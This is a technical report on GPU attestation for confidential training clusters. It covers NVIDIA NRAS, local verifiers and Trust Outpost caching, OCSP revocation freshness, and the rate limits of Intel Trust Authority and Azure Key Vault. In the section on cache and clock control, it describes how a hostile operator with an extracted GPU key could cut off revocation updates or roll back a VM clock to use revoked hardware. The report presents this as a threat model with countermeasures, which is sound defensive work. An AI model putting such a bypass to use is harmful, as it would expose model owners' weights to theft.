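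NVIDIA measures availability as a "non-500 response" from the health endpoint, where 500 is the standard code for an internal server error. This shows whether the service is running, but gives little indication of whether it can attest thousands of GPUs promptly. The health endpoint could still return a normal response if NRAS throttled most of a customer's requests or took a minute to answer each one. NVIDIA separately commits to delivering 95% of the contracted capacity for DGX Cloud, its service for renting GPU systems, but makes no capacity commitment for attestation.

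The agreement is also unclear about whether failures of the supporting services count as downtime. In the commercial terms, NVIDIA defines its attestation services as NRAS, RIM and OCSP together, but in the service level agreement it refers to a single health endpoint. That endpoint may return an error when the OCSP service is down, or it may report the problem in a response that still counts as available. The difference could be large. If each of the three services were available 99% of the time and failed independently, all three would be up together only 97% of the time, and at least one would be down for about 21 hours in a 30-day month.

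NVIDIA aims to resolve a critical incident within 24 hours of classifying it as critical, but it doesn't guarantee this. The only compensation for missing the availability target is a credit that extends the subscription by the length of the interruption, rounded up to the nearest hour. The customer has to claim it within two months of the start of the incident. A one-hour outage on its own earns no credit, because it leaves availability for the month above 99%. If an eight-hour outage delayed a 16,384-GPU launch by eight hours, the customer would lose about 131,000 GPU-hours and receive eight extra hours of its confidential computing subscription. A customer who needs more protection would have to negotiate separate terms or arrange another way to verify its GPUs.

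### The public record of outages

NVIDIA lists NRAS, RIM and OCSP as separate components on the status page for NGC (NVIDIA GPU Cloud), its catalogue of software and online services, so an operator can see which of them is down if NVIDIA reports it. In June 2025, the page showed all three as operational (NVIDIA, 2025). The only incident reported in the preceding two weeks was on 10 June and lasted two hours and 40 minutes. NVIDIA described it as affecting NGC services in general and named no components, so it is not evidence of an attestation outage.

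For the period since then, Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History* (2026), a third-party summary of NVIDIA's status page, lists 14 incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, totaling almost 71 hours. Most involved Cloud Functions, a service for running customers' code, and no entry names NRAS, RIM or OCSP. The summary may be incomplete, but it gives no reason to think that attestation had a major outage in those months.

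One of these incidents, in February 2026, affected NGC's core services for about an hour. Customers create their attestation keys through NGC, so a failure there might prevent them from replacing an expired key. Pingoru lists no effect on attestation itself.

The lack of reported outages is only weak evidence that NRAS can handle a large launch. Companies usually post incidents that affect many customers for a noticeable time. If NRAS slowed down for five minutes because one customer had started 2,048 nodes, the status page would probably still show it as operational.

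## Checking GPUs locally: NVIDIA's local verifier and Trust Outpost

An operator who doesn't want a launch to depend on NRAS can appraise the GPU evidence on site. NVIDIA offers a local verifier that runs on each node, and Trust Outpost, which runs on the customer's premises and stores collateral for the whole cluster. Both still depend on NVIDIA, because only NVIDIA can sign a RIM or confirm that it hasn't revoked a GPU's certificate. A site can keep copies of RIMs and of NVIDIA's revocation responses. A RIM may stay usable for years, but the revocation responses seem to last only a day, which limits how long an on-site verifier can work without contacting NVIDIA.

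### What leaves the site during a launch

With NRAS, a Blackwell cluster of 2,048 nodes makes only one outside call per node, because NVIDIA's servers fetch the collateral themselves.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* confirms that the local verifier still needs the RIM and OCSP services. NVIDIA's documentation for *Release/v2.3.0* called this arrangement "hybrid attestation", which describes it better than the current name.

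If the verifiers start with nothing stored, the cluster makes the 32,768 RIM downloads and 49,152 OCSP queries calculated earlier. That calculation left out the RIMs' certificates, which NVIDIA's software also checks, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. At one query per RIM, these checks add 32,768 OCSP queries, for a total of 114,688 calls.

Trust Outpost is meant to keep most of these calls on site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises system that caches RIM and OCSP data, aimed at large deployments and sites with strict rules about where data may go. The table assumes Blackwell nodes and leaves out the processor's evidence. For Trust Outpost, it also assumes that nodes omit nonces from their OCSP queries.

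| Arrangement | Where appraisal happens | Calls that leave the site at launch |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS | NVIDIA's servers | 2,048 |
| Local verifiers, nothing stored | Each node | 114,688 |
| Local verifiers, RIMs on disk | Each node | 81,920 |
| Trust Outpost, empty cache | On site | About 16,400 |
| Trust Outpost, full cache | On site | 0 |

With an empty cache, nearly all the remaining calls are OCSP queries about the 16,384 GPU identity certificates. The two RIMs and the certificates shared by the whole fleet account for only a few. An operator who fills the cache before the launch can avoid all outside calls.

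Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use Trust Outpost. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, subscribers can download it as a container, as a Helm chart (a package for installing software on a Kubernetes cluster) and as source code, which an owner can inspect. The operator gives it a service key for authenticating to NVIDIA's services. The nodes probably don't need that key, so the operator wouldn't have to distribute one to 2,048 machines that haven't yet passed attestation.

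The launch still causes a burst of calls, but they now travel over the local network. If the nodes send all 114,688 calls to Trust Outpost and it answers 1,000 per second, it needs almost two minutes to answer them all. Returning a stored file takes little computation, so a much higher rate may be possible, but the operator has to measure it. The operator should also run a second copy of Trust Outpost, because a failure of the only copy would stop the launch, as an NRAS outage would.

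### Storing RIMs

The software in a given driver or firmware version doesn't change, so the expected measurements in its RIM don't either. A RIM downloaded last year is as good as a new one unless NVIDIA has issued a corrected file or revoked the certificate that signed it.

NVIDIA's RIM service sends no cache-control headers, but the IETF page shows that each response includes a digest of the RIM and the time of its last update. A cache can check these once a day and replace its copy if they have changed. Expiry may not be a concern for years, because the certificate used to sign RIMs for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card is valid until the end of 2039, though the certificates for GPU RIMs may expire sooner.

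NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* explains that the company's newer attestation software can read RIMs from a folder on disk. For a fleet with one driver version and one VBIOS version, that folder needs only two files, which the operator can include in the image that every VM boots from. The guide's complete example creates a folder-based RIM store but doesn't attach it to the attestation it runs. Anyone who copies the example should disconnect the network and check that the verifier uses the folder.

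The operator has to add a new driver's RIM before installing the driver. Otherwise, every upgraded node will fail attestation, even though nothing is wrong with the driver. Attesting one upgraded node first would reveal the mistake.

A verifier that reads a RIM from disk still needs a current OCSP answer for the RIM's certificate, as well as for the GPU's. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, if NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind a RIM, the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and the customer must switch to a version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked. In a fleet with a single driver version, revoking the certificate for that version's RIM would make every node fail at the next launch.

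### Storing revocation answers

An OCSP answer gives a certificate's status as good, revoked or unknown. It also contains the time at which the status was correct and, usually, the time by which newer information will be available. NVIDIA signs the whole answer, so a cache can pass it on but can't alter it.

The example answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for exactly one day, starting at 05:56:09 on 11 September 2024. Its issuer is named "NVIDIA Reference Value", so the certificate is probably one that signs RIMs. Answers about GPU identity certificates might last for a different period, so an operator should check the dates in real answers before setting a schedule. The calculations below assume that every answer lasts one day.

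The internet standard for using OCSP at large scale, *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues), allows certificate issuers to sign responses in advance and requires clients to cache them. Clients must reject expired responses, with a small allowance for differences between clocks.

Nonces prevent this kind of reuse because a cache doesn't have NVIDIA's private key, so it can't add a new nonce to an old answer and re-sign it. It can either forward the query to NVIDIA, which defeats the purpose of caching, or return a stored answer without the nonce.

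Whether the stored answer works depends on the client. Ito and colleagues recommend that a client accept an answer without the nonce if it is still in date. This keeps the client compatible with services that sign answers in advance, but it gives up most of the nonce's protection. The nonce protects a client only if the client rejects answers without it, because an attacker on the network can intercept the query and return an earlier answer that has no nonce (Sharma, 2024, *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension*).

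NVIDIA's local verifier seems to require a nonce in OCSP responses by default. In February 2025, NVIDIA added an option to turn these nonces off and let customers change the addresses of the RIM and OCSP services. An operator needs both changes to use a cache, because the verifier must send its queries to the cache's address and accept stored responses.

In that release, the nonce option covered only local GPU attestation. The 8,192 switches in a Hopper cluster of this size would still have needed live OCSP answers, so cached answers for the GPUs would not have been enough to launch during an OCSP outage. Blackwell doesn't have this problem because its switches don't need attestation. Neither the *Configuration Guide* nor NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, which both cover the newer software, lists an option to turn nonces off. An operator who plans to launch with cached answers should first confirm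 that the installed version accepts them.

### The security cost of an old answer

Suppose a verifier caches OCSP responses for a time *D*. If it fetches a "good" response for a GPU at noon and NVIDIA revokes that GPU's certificate a minute later, the verifier will accept the GPU until the cached response expires, almost *D* after the revocation. If revocations come at random times, the average delay is *D*/2. An attestation token issued just before the response expires extends the delay by the token's lifetime.

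The number of GPUs affected also depends on how often NVIDIA revokes them. If *N* GPUs start a job and NVIDIA revokes a fraction λ of certificates per year, the expected number that pass on outdated answers is at most

*N* × λ × *D*,

with *D* in years. Take a purely hypothetical rate of 0.1% per year. With 16,384 GPUs and answers that are all a day old, the expected number is 0.045, or about one GPU in every 22 launches. With answers an hour old, it falls to about one in every 530.

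A cache can usually supply much newer answers than *D* allows. If it replaces its answers every hour, they are never more than an hour old while NVIDIA's service is running. If the service fails, the cache can keep using them until they expire, so their validity period determines how long the site can keep working during an outage.

The table shows this for 16,384 identity certificates, with each answer valid for one day. It assumes that NVIDIA signs a new answer for each query, as the example suggests, rather than reusing one answer all day.

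| Refresh interval | Average queries per second | Oldest answer in normal operation | Outage the cache can always bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.6 | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| 6 hours | 0.76 | 6 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 hours | 0.38 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.19 | 24 hours | None |

Hourly refreshes look like the best choice if NVIDIA's rate limits allow them. They cover nearly all of the 24 hours in which NVIDIA aims to resolve a critical incident, and their 4.6 queries per second is a light load compared with a launch burst. Refreshing once a day is risky because an outage might begin just as the answers expire.

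The cache should also spread its queries over the interval. Answers fetched at the same time also expire at the same time, so a cache that fills during a 9 a.m. launch could send the same burst of queries at 9 a.m. the next day. Ito and colleagues warn of such bursts and let the OCSP service direct clients to refresh before the expiry time. The few answers about issuing certificates need particular care because every node uses them, and one expired answer would stop the whole fleet.

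Using day-old revocation data adds little to the existing risk in a long training run. The verifier checks each GPU when the job starts, so if NVIDIA revokes a certificate on the third day of a 30-day run, the revocation has no effect until that node restarts. A revoked GPU could remain in use for up to 30 days if the verifier uses live revocation data at launch, or up to 31 if the data is a day old.

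This comparison is less reassuring when a revocation follows the discovery of an attack. An attacker with a stolen GPU key or knowledge of a driver flaw may hurry to use it before the caches expire. The owner's best response is to delete the stored answers and refuse new launches until the cache has fetched replacements. The owner first has to learn of the revocation from a source other than the cache, such as NVIDIA's security notices.

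### Who should control the cache and the clock

A hostile cache operator can keep using something that NVIDIA has revoked, but can't forge a RIM or a revocation answer, because the verifier checks NVIDIA's signatures. Old answers also can't make a GPU pass if its measurements are wrong.

An operator with a private key extracted from a GPU could run a program that imitates the GPU and signs false reports. If the verifier accepted the reports, the confidential VM would send the model's weights to the program, and the operator could read them. A live check stops this once NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate. But if the operator cuts the cache off from NVIDIA before the revocation, the cache can keep serving its last answer that the certificate is valid, and the verifier can't distinguish this from an ordinary outage. An operator could use the same method to keep using a driver with a known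 flaw after NVIDIA revoked its RIM.

The expiry date normally ends such an attack within a day, but only if the verifier's clock is right, which is why Ito and colleagues require an accurate source of time. A virtual machine usually gets its time from the host or over the network, and a hostile operator may control both. In 2026, the operator could set the clock back to the afternoon of 11 September 2024 and make a verifier accept an answer from that day. A nonce would prevent this because the old answer couldn't contain it.

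The owner of the weights therefore has to control the verifier's software, its limit on the age of answers and its source of time. Anyone can run the storage, as long as the verifier checks every signature and date. The simplest way to get a trustworthy clock is to run the verifier on the owner's machines. If the verifier has to run inside the rented VM, it could include the dates of the OCSP answers in its signed result. The key broker could then compare those dates with its own clock before releasing a key.

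NVIDIA's reference design instead assigns this job to the platform operator and the security team, who are responsible for the network and storage items in *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, including the collateral cache. That is reasonable if the model's developer owns the cluster. On rented servers, though, confidential computing is supposed to protect the weights from the platform operator, and that operator can always serve answers up to a day old, no matter how often it promises to refresh them.

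One customer raised the same question with NVIDIA in *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, complaining that NVIDIA had documented no caching strategy or refresh interval for local verification. The customer asked who should control the cache to prevent attacks that use outdated revocation data, and suggested that even a sample caching proxy would help.

### Appraisal without an outside connection

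NVIDIA's *Integration Options* recommends the local verifier for air-gapped clusters, which have no outside network connection, and says it has "zero network dependencies after setup". One developer tried this with an H200 in a TDX virtual machine on an air-gapped network, but the attestation failed because the OCSP request timed out.

The verifier contacts the OCSP service by default, so the developer hadn't necessarily made a mistake. NVIDIA's promise holds only if whoever sets up the verifier stores all the collateral and points the verifier to it, and only until the OCSP responses expire. With the *Configuration Guide*'s sample settings (a 10-second connection timeout and five retries), one unreachable service could delay a node by a minute or more before it reported an error.

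NVIDIA's tools allow evidence collection and appraisal to happen on different machines. The *Command Reference* describes a command that writes the evidence and certificates for every GPU to a file. Another command appraises that file later, as long as the user supplies the matching nonce. An offline appraisal could work like this:

1. The verifier, on a machine inside the isolated site, generates a nonce and sends it to the node.
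2. The node collects signed reports from its eight GPUs and returns the file.
3. The verifier checks the signatures on the certificates, up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.
4. It looks up the stored OCSP answers for the GPU and RIM certificates, and checks their signatures and dates.
5. It compares each GPU's measurements with the RIMs on disk and sends the result to a key broker on the same site.

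For step 4, the site needs a small server that returns stored OCSP responses. The *Configuration Guide* describes a folder for RIMs, but for OCSP it offers only a client that queries a web address. Trust Outpost could serve the stored responses, though it needs some contact with NVIDIA to stay current. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* now lists Trust Outpost's network dependency as "low", changed from "none" in an earlier version.

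Keeping such a site up to date takes regular work. Someone has to export the GPU certificates once, and again whenever a GPU is replaced. A connected machine then queries NVIDIA for the status of each certificate, without nonces, and the operator carries the answers into the site. At about a kilobyte each, the answers for 16,384 GPUs take up 16 MB, and fetching them at 10 queries per second takes 27 minutes.

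The operator must repeat this delivery every day to keep the answers current. A launch planned for Monday morning needs only one delivery, but a training run that lasts weeks will have unplanned restarts. If a node fails on the tenth day and its replacement needs a fresh VM, Monday's answers will have expired. The operator can make daily deliveries for the whole run or risk having a restart wait for the next one. Accepting expired answers would avoid the wait but give a hostile operator more time to use revoked hardware.

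A revocation list would make the routine easier. It is a single signed file of all the certificates an issuer has revoked, so the site wouldn't need a separate response for each GPU. AMD publishes such lists for its processors. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes how its customers fetch AMD's certificates on a connected machine, copy them across and load a revocation list by hand. Anjuna's software won't attest a machine if the list isn't current. NVIDIA publishes a revocation list for at least one of its issuers, the one behind the ConnectX-7 RIMs, but its GPU verifier relies on OCSP.

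Software can also make network calls that its users don't expect. For example, NVIDIA's tools downloaded the files that define the format of switch RIMs until July 2025, when NVIDIA included those files in the software to avoid the calls. The only convincing way to test an offline setup is to run a complete attestation with the network disconnected, and to repeat it after every software update.

### Is NRAS the most secure option?

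NVIDIA rates the security of NRAS as "highest" and that of both on-site arrangements as "high". *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* attributes the NRAS rating to comprehensive verification by NVIDIA's cloud services. Elsewhere NVIDIA mentions automatic updates, audit trails and certificate infrastructure that it manages. Its *Deployment Guide* recommends remote attestation for most production deployments, although the command-line tool uses the local verifier by default.

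The rating has some basis, because NRAS runs on machines that the cluster's operator can't touch. The operator therefore can't alter its software, freeze its revocation data or turn back its clock. With a verifier inside the VM, the key broker has to use the processor's evidence to check that the verifier's own software is genuine. If the owner gets any of this wrong, a machine that should fail might pass. Customers without staff to maintain a verifier are probably safer with NRAS.

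But the rating doesn't show that NRAS checks a GPU more thoroughly. A local verifier with OCSP nonces turned on uses the same RIMs and gets equally fresh revocation answers. If the owner runs it on a trusted machine outside the cluster, the cluster's operator can't interfere with it either. Most of the extra risk comes from old answers and poor administration, and an owner can limit both.

The owner must already trust NVIDIA to make the GPUs, protect their keys and sign the RIMs. With NRAS, the owner must also trust an online service and the key that signs its tokens. An attacker who stole that key could issue a passing token for any GPU, but a key broker that relied on an on-site verifier wouldn't accept it.

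NVIDIA's ranking also barely covers availability, which matters more for a synchronous job on 16,384 GPUs than for a single server. A cluster that depends on NRAS can't start while NRAS is down or throttling its requests. A cluster with a full cache that it refreshes hourly can start during an outage of up to 23 hours. But a revocation may then take an hour to reach the verifier in normal operation, and up to a day during an outage or when someone blocks the updates. For most training jobs this seems a good trade-off, as long as the owner controls the verifier and its clock.

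An owner could also try a live OCSP query with a nonce first, and accept a stored answer only if the live query fails. This gives fresh answers when the service is up and still lets the job start during an outage. A hostile operator could block the live queries to force the verifier to use its cache, so the owner should still set the age limit as if every answer came from the cache. An alert whenever the verifier falls back to stored answers would let the owner check whether NVIDIA's service is down before releasing the keys.

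## Intel Trust Authority and Microsoft Azure Attestation

NRAS and NVIDIA's on-site tools appraise only NVIDIA's hardware. A node also needs a verifier for the processor's report on its confidential VM, because checking the GPUs achieves little if the host can read the VM's memory. Two hosted services can appraise that report. Intel Trust Authority appraises the processor and the GPUs in the same request, but at Intel's published rate limit, a 16,384-GPU launch could take 10 or 20 minutes. Microsoft Azure Attestation covers the confidential VM but not the GPUs. Microsoft's descriptions of it don't include a rate limit, but Microsoft does limit requests to Azure Key Vault, which would release the keys.

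### One request for the processor and eight GPUs

On a node with Intel TDX, Intel's client software collects the processor's report and the evidence from up to eight GPUs and sends them together to Intel Trust Authority. The service appraises the processor's report and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. When NRAS returns its token, Intel Trust Authority checks the token's signing certificate and copies the results into its own token. The key broker then needs to check only one signature and can read the overall GPU result alongside the VM's measurements.

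The node makes one call instead of two, but it still depends on both companies' services. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of a token, even if the processor's report is valid. Intel recommends that clients retry.

The node can include its NRAS API key in the request, and Intel passes it on to NVIDIA. The key may matter more here than in a direct call, because requests from many Intel customers reach NVIDIA from Intel's servers. Without keys, NVIDIA probably can't tell these customers apart, and one customer's launch might use up their shared allowance.

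The processor check can also stop a launch. According to Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026), Trust Authority always compares the processor with Intel's latest security data. If Intel has published a firmware fix since the last launch and the operator hasn't installed it, the processors may now be out of date. A key broker that accepts only up-to-date processors would then refuse all 2,048 nodes. Attesting one node first would reveal this too.

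Intel lists only its own SGX and TDX as processor types in these tokens, so a cluster with AMD processors needs another verifier for its confidential VMs.

### A thousand requests in five minutes

Intel Trust Authority allows 1,000 requests per five minutes (Intel, 2025), an average of 3.3 per second. This is a thirtieth of the rate assumed in the earlier calculations. The service throttles a client that exceeds the limit, and the client may receive HTTP error 429, "Too Many Requests".

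Suppose Intel counts requests in fixed windows and a new window opens just as the launch begins. If each window lasts *W* and admits *L* requests, and the nodes use every new allowance immediately, the last of *N* requests gets through after

*T* = (⌈*N*/*L*⌉ − 1) × *W*,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 2,048 composite requests, 1,000 get through at the start, another 1,000 after five minutes and the last 48 after ten. If each node also fetches a nonce from Intel, the total doubles to 4,096, because the nonce comes from the same rate-limited interface.

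| Launch of 16,384 GPUs | Requests | Last request gets through after | Idle GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs per VM, no nonce from Intel | 2,048 | 10 minutes | 2,731 |
| Eight GPUs per VM, with nonce | 4,096 | 20 minutes | 5,461 |
| One GPU per VM, no nonce from Intel | 16,384 | 80 minutes | 21,845 |
| One GPU per VM, with nonce | 32,768 | 160 minutes | 43,691 |

The last column assumes that every GPU is idle until the last node passes. In practice, nodes that pass early can use part of the wait to fetch their keys and start loading the weights, which they have to do anyway. The loss is still significant if the whole job often restarts on fresh VMs. With one restart a day, a 10-minute wait takes up 0.7% of the cluster's time and a 20-minute wait takes up 1.4%.

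In the first two rows, 48 nodes cause the last five minutes of the wait. A job with 2,000 nodes would finish attestation after 5 minutes without nonces or 15 with them. An operator who needs all 2,048 nodes could attest 48 of them in an earlier window and save about 1,365 GPU-hours.

Intel doesn't specify how it counts the five minutes, which affects the wait. If its windows follow the clock and the launch begins near the end of one, the second allowance arrives almost at once, and 2,048 requests take little more than five minutes. If Intel instead refills the allowance continuously, 1,000 requests get through at the start and the other 1,048 follow at 3.3 per second, which takes 5.2 minutes. With nonces, either method reduces the wait to about 15 minutes.

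Nonces also make the order of requests important. If all 2,048 nodes ask for a nonce at the start, those requests use up the first window's allowance. The 1,000 nodes that receive one can't submit their evidence for another five minutes, and Intel warns that a nonce may expire during a long delay. A node with an expired nonce has to fetch another, which uses more of the allowance. The scheduler can avoid this by releasing 500 nodes per window, so that each node makes both its requests in the same window. The last 48 nodes still start after 20 minutes, as in the table.

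Intel's nonce may be unnecessary. It is optional in the token format, and the client can add its own data to what the processor signs. The key broker could supply a random number for the processor and GPU reports, then check for it in the token. This would halve the number of requests and still prevent replay, provided that Intel accepts composite requests without its own nonce, which one test request could confirm.

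A long queue needs different retry settings from a short one. If the waits between retries start at one second and double each time, a client needs ten retries to cover a 10-minute wait and eleven to cover 20 minutes. The final window can still admit 952 retries after the last 48 of 2,048 requests, which leaves some room for failures.

An NRAS failure could use up the spare Intel allowance, because each retry of a composite request probably counts against it. When NRAS recovers, the nodes might have to wait up to five more minutes for Intel. The wait could be longer if Intel used a rolling window and also counted the requests it refused, because nodes that kept retrying could hold the count above 1,000 indefinitely. After several refusals, clients should therefore wait minutes rather than seconds before retrying.

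Intel also limits each request to 500,000 bytes. A request covering eight GPUs has about 60,000 bytes for each GPU's report and certificates, which is probably plenty for 64 measurements and five certificates.

The rate limit comes from Intel's interface reference of April 2025, so an operator should confirm it before planning around it. Intel doesn't say there whether the limit applies per API key, customer or network address, or whether it can be raised. Intel's *User roles and API keys* distinguishes a Starter plan with five users from an Enterprise plan with unlimited users, but a launch needs more requests rather than more user accounts. Intel offers the service free with optional paid support, and a customer with a support contract could ask Intel about the limit.

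A rehearsal in Intel's Pilot environment would be slower still, because Intel limits it to two requests per second. At that rate, 2,048 requests take 17 minutes and 4,096 take 34. A rehearsal there can show whether nodes respond properly to refusals, but not how long the real launch will take.

### Intel's local GPU verifier

According to Intel, Trust Authority has an option to appraise GPU evidence with a locally deployed NVIDIA verifier instead of sending it to NRAS. The verifier is local to Trust Authority, not to the node, so the node still sends its evidence to Intel. Intel's description does not suggest that the 1,000-request limit changes.

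The option removes only the appraisal call to NRAS. The verifier still obtains RIMs and revocation status from NVIDIA, so it depends on the same RIM and OCSP services as a verifier on the node. If each service is available 99% of the time, as assumed earlier, removing NRAS would raise the combined availability of NVIDIA's services from 97% to 98%, but Intel's service would also have to be running.

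The local verifier's effect on NVIDIA's traffic depends on what it stores. With the NRAS route, Intel makes 2,048 calls to NVIDIA for the whole cluster. The local verifier would make up to 114,688 calls if it stored nothing, or about 16,400 if it reused shared collateral as Trust Outpost does. Intel's description of the local verifier doesn't mention a cache.

Intel's rate limit would at least spread this load. Each five-minute window admits evidence from 1,000 nodes, or 8,000 GPUs, so the OCSP service would receive at most about 8,000 queries for GPU identity certificates per window. But those queries could all arrive within seconds if the nodes submitted their evidence as soon as the window opened. Spacing the submissions evenly would reduce the load to about 27 such queries per second without lengthening the launch much.

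As of June 2026, Intel was also still working to make the option's error handling match that of NRAS. A client that uses NRAS's error details to decide whether to retry might therefore misinterpret a failure from the local verifier. The option is most useful when NRAS is down or throttling requests.

### Azure Attestation's providers and tokens

An Azure confidential VM needs attestation before its owner's software runs. When a VM with an AMD processor boots, the platform automatically sends the processor's report to Azure Attestation. Microsoft says the service returns a token that releases the keys for the VM's virtual security chip and disk. If the attestation fails, the VM doesn't boot.

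A training job then needs a further attestation, because the software inside the VM must present a token to obtain the keys to the weights and data. Each VM therefore requires at least two appraisals. A 16,384-GPU job requires at least 4,096 appraisals with eight GPUs per VM, or 32,768 with one.

Nodes send their evidence to an attestation provider, which is an endpoint with a policy attached. *Microsoft Azure Attestation is now generally available* (Dittakavi, 2021) describes two types. Microsoft runs a shared provider in each region, which customers can use without setup. Customers can also create their own provider with a custom policy, such as one that issues tokens only to VMs with particular measurements. Microsoft doesn't say that these custom providers have separate capacity, so creating one may not protect a launch from other customers' traffic.

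If a region fails, Azure redirects its providers' traffic to a paired region, and nodes can keep using the same address. Connections already open during a launch end in server errors or timeouts. If 2,048 nodes are waiting at that moment, they may all retry together against the paired region, so they need random delays between attempts. Customers can't create providers in the failed region until it recovers, so an owner who might need a second provider should create it well before the launch.

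Azure Attestation tokens last eight hours, and Microsoft doesn't let customers change this. The long lifetime is convenient for a large launch because the scheduler can spread the attestations over an hour, and the first token will still be valid when the last node passes. Nodes could also attest before the owner has decided exactly when to start.

The drawback is that a key broker may act on a result that is almost eight hours old and miss a recent revocation. The token records when Microsoft issued it, so an owner who runs the key broker can reject any token older than, say, ten minutes. Azure Key Vault offers less control because its release policies can only test whether a claim equals a fixed value, so they can't set a maximum age.

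Unlike Intel's service, Azure Attestation is run by the company that operates the machines it checks. This matters because a model's owner uses confidential computing on Azure partly to avoid trusting Microsoft with the weights. Microsoft therefore runs the critical parts of the service inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that Microsoft's administrators can't read. The certificate behind each token includes evidence about that enclave, so the key broker can check the verifier as well as the node.

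This extra check creates another way for a launch to fail. One of the values a careful broker would compare is the identity of the key that signs the enclave's code, which Microsoft occasionally changes. Microsoft announces the new value two months before using it and stops using the old one a month later. During that month the broker should accept both. A broker that still accepted only the old value afterwards would reject every node in the cluster, even though the nodes and the verifier were working normally.

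Neither Microsoft's overview of Azure Attestation nor its FAQ gives a request limit, so an operator would have to measure how long 4,096 appraisals take or ask Microsoft.

Microsoft's availability commitment is unclear too. *Attestation types and scenarios* promises "a strong service-level agreement" for the service and also describes it as free. But Microsoft's service level agreement of December 2025 does not list Azure Attestation among the services it covers, and it excludes free services from claims and credits (Microsoft, 2025). Customers should therefore assume they would receive no compensation for an outage unless Microsoft has agreed to it separately.

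### Releasing keys from Azure Key Vault

Once a node on Azure has its token, it needs a key from Azure Key Vault or from Managed HSM, a version with dedicated hardware. An HSM, or hardware security module, is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. The operation that a confidential VM uses is called "release", and Microsoft describes it in these steps:

1. The owner creates an exportable key in an HSM and attaches a policy naming the attestation provider and the claims that a token must contain.
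2. The node obtains its token from Azure Attestation. The token includes a public key whose private half stays inside the VM.
3. The node obtains an access token for its managed identity, an account that Azure assigns to the VM.
4. The node sends both tokens to Key Vault, which checks the identity's permissions and compares the attestation token with the policy.
5. Key Vault encrypts the released key with the VM's public key and returns it.

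Someone who copies the attestation token can't use it to read the released key, because only the VM can decrypt the response. But the node depends on Azure's identity service as well as on Azure Attestation and Key Vault, and a failure in any of them delays the job.

The owner can reduce dependence on a single attestation provider by listing several in the policy. If the providers are in two regions, a node that can't get a token from one can try the other. The owner has to add them before the launch, because a token from a provider missing from the policy won't release the key.

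Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits* doesn't list the release operation separately, so release presumably falls under "all other transactions" for HSM keys. The limit depends on the key's type and length. For RSA keys, each vault allows 2,000 transactions per ten seconds at 2,048 bits, 500 at 3,072 bits and 250 at 4,096 bits. A newer edition of the page, for Azure in China, gives the same numbers.

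The table applies the fixed-window formula to one key release per VM, all from one vault.

| RSA key length | Releases per 10 seconds | Last of 2,048 VMs | Last of 16,384 single-GPU VMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | 2,000 | 10 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 3,072 bits | 500 | 40 seconds | 320 seconds |
| 4,096 bits | 250 | 80 seconds | 650 seconds |

With eight GPUs per VM, even the slowest case leaves the cluster idle for 80 seconds, or about 364 GPU-hours, which is much shorter than the wait under Intel's rate limit. With one GPU per VM and 4,096-bit keys, the wait is almost 11 minutes, or about 2,960 GPU-hours. Each additional key per VM adds proportionally to the load, so an owner should release one key that unlocks all the others instead of separate keys for the weights, the data and the checkpoints.

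Disk encryption may use the same transaction allowance. Jha (2025), in *Azure Confidential computing VM and OS disk encryption through HSM backed key*, shows how customers can encrypt a confidential VM's disk with their own HSM key, including on Azure's H100 machines. If that key is in the same vault as the training key, every boot adds at least one transaction. Storing the keys in separate vaults prevents boot traffic from delaying the release of the training key.

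Using several vaults also speeds up a launch. The owner can encrypt the same data key with a different RSA key in each vault and divide the nodes among the vaults. With two vaults and 2,048-bit keys, each vault serves 1,024 nodes, and no node has to wait.

A subscription-wide limit prevents unlimited scaling, but Microsoft's documents give different figures for it. The service limits page sets it at five times the limit for one vault, or 10,000 transactions per ten seconds for 2,048-bit HSM keys. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* gives 5,000 for HSM transactions. For 16,384 single-GPU VMs with enough vaults, the last release would come after 10 seconds under the higher limit and 30 seconds under the lower one, both of which are acceptable.

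Above its limit, Key Vault returns error 429, as Intel does. In its throttling guidance, Microsoft writes that refused requests don't count against the limit, and later that all requests do. Until Microsoft resolves this contradiction, operators should assume that careless retries make the delay worse. Microsoft recommends waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, a total of 31 seconds, after which it expects the refusals to have stopped. A cluster that uses 4,096-bit keys needs 80 seconds in the table's best case, so some nodes would stop retrying while Key Vault was working normally. Two more waits, of 32 and 64 seconds, would be enough.

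Microsoft also suggests that one machine fetch a secret and pass it to the rest. This would reduce 2,048 Key Vault releases to one, but in a confidential cluster that machine would have to check the attestation of every other node before sharing the key. It would become the cluster's key broker and would need enough capacity for those checks, as well as a backup, because the job couldn't start if it failed.

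Managed HSM has no fixed limit on cryptographic operations. Microsoft publishes measured speeds, but none for key release. Related operations range from 10 per second for backing up a key to about 2,000 per second for wrapping one (encrypting it with another key). Releasing a key to each of 2,048 nodes would take almost three and a half minutes at the backup speed and about a second at the wrapping speed. These speeds are for one of the three partitions in each Managed HSM. Throughput can be up to three times higher when all three are running, but Microsoft advises customers who need a guaranteed rate to plan for one.

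Unlike Azure Attestation, Key Vault and Managed HSM both have an availability commitment. In its 2025 agreement, Microsoft commits to 99.99% for Key Vault, which allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and 99.9% for Managed HSM, which allows about 43 minutes. The Managed HSM commitment rises to 99.99% if the customer replicates the HSM across regions. A minute counts as downtime only if every attempt in that minute fails or takes longer than five seconds. Failures caused by exceeding a quota don't count, so a customer gets no credit if Key Vault throttles a launch for ten minutes.

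### Checking the GPUs before Azure releases the key

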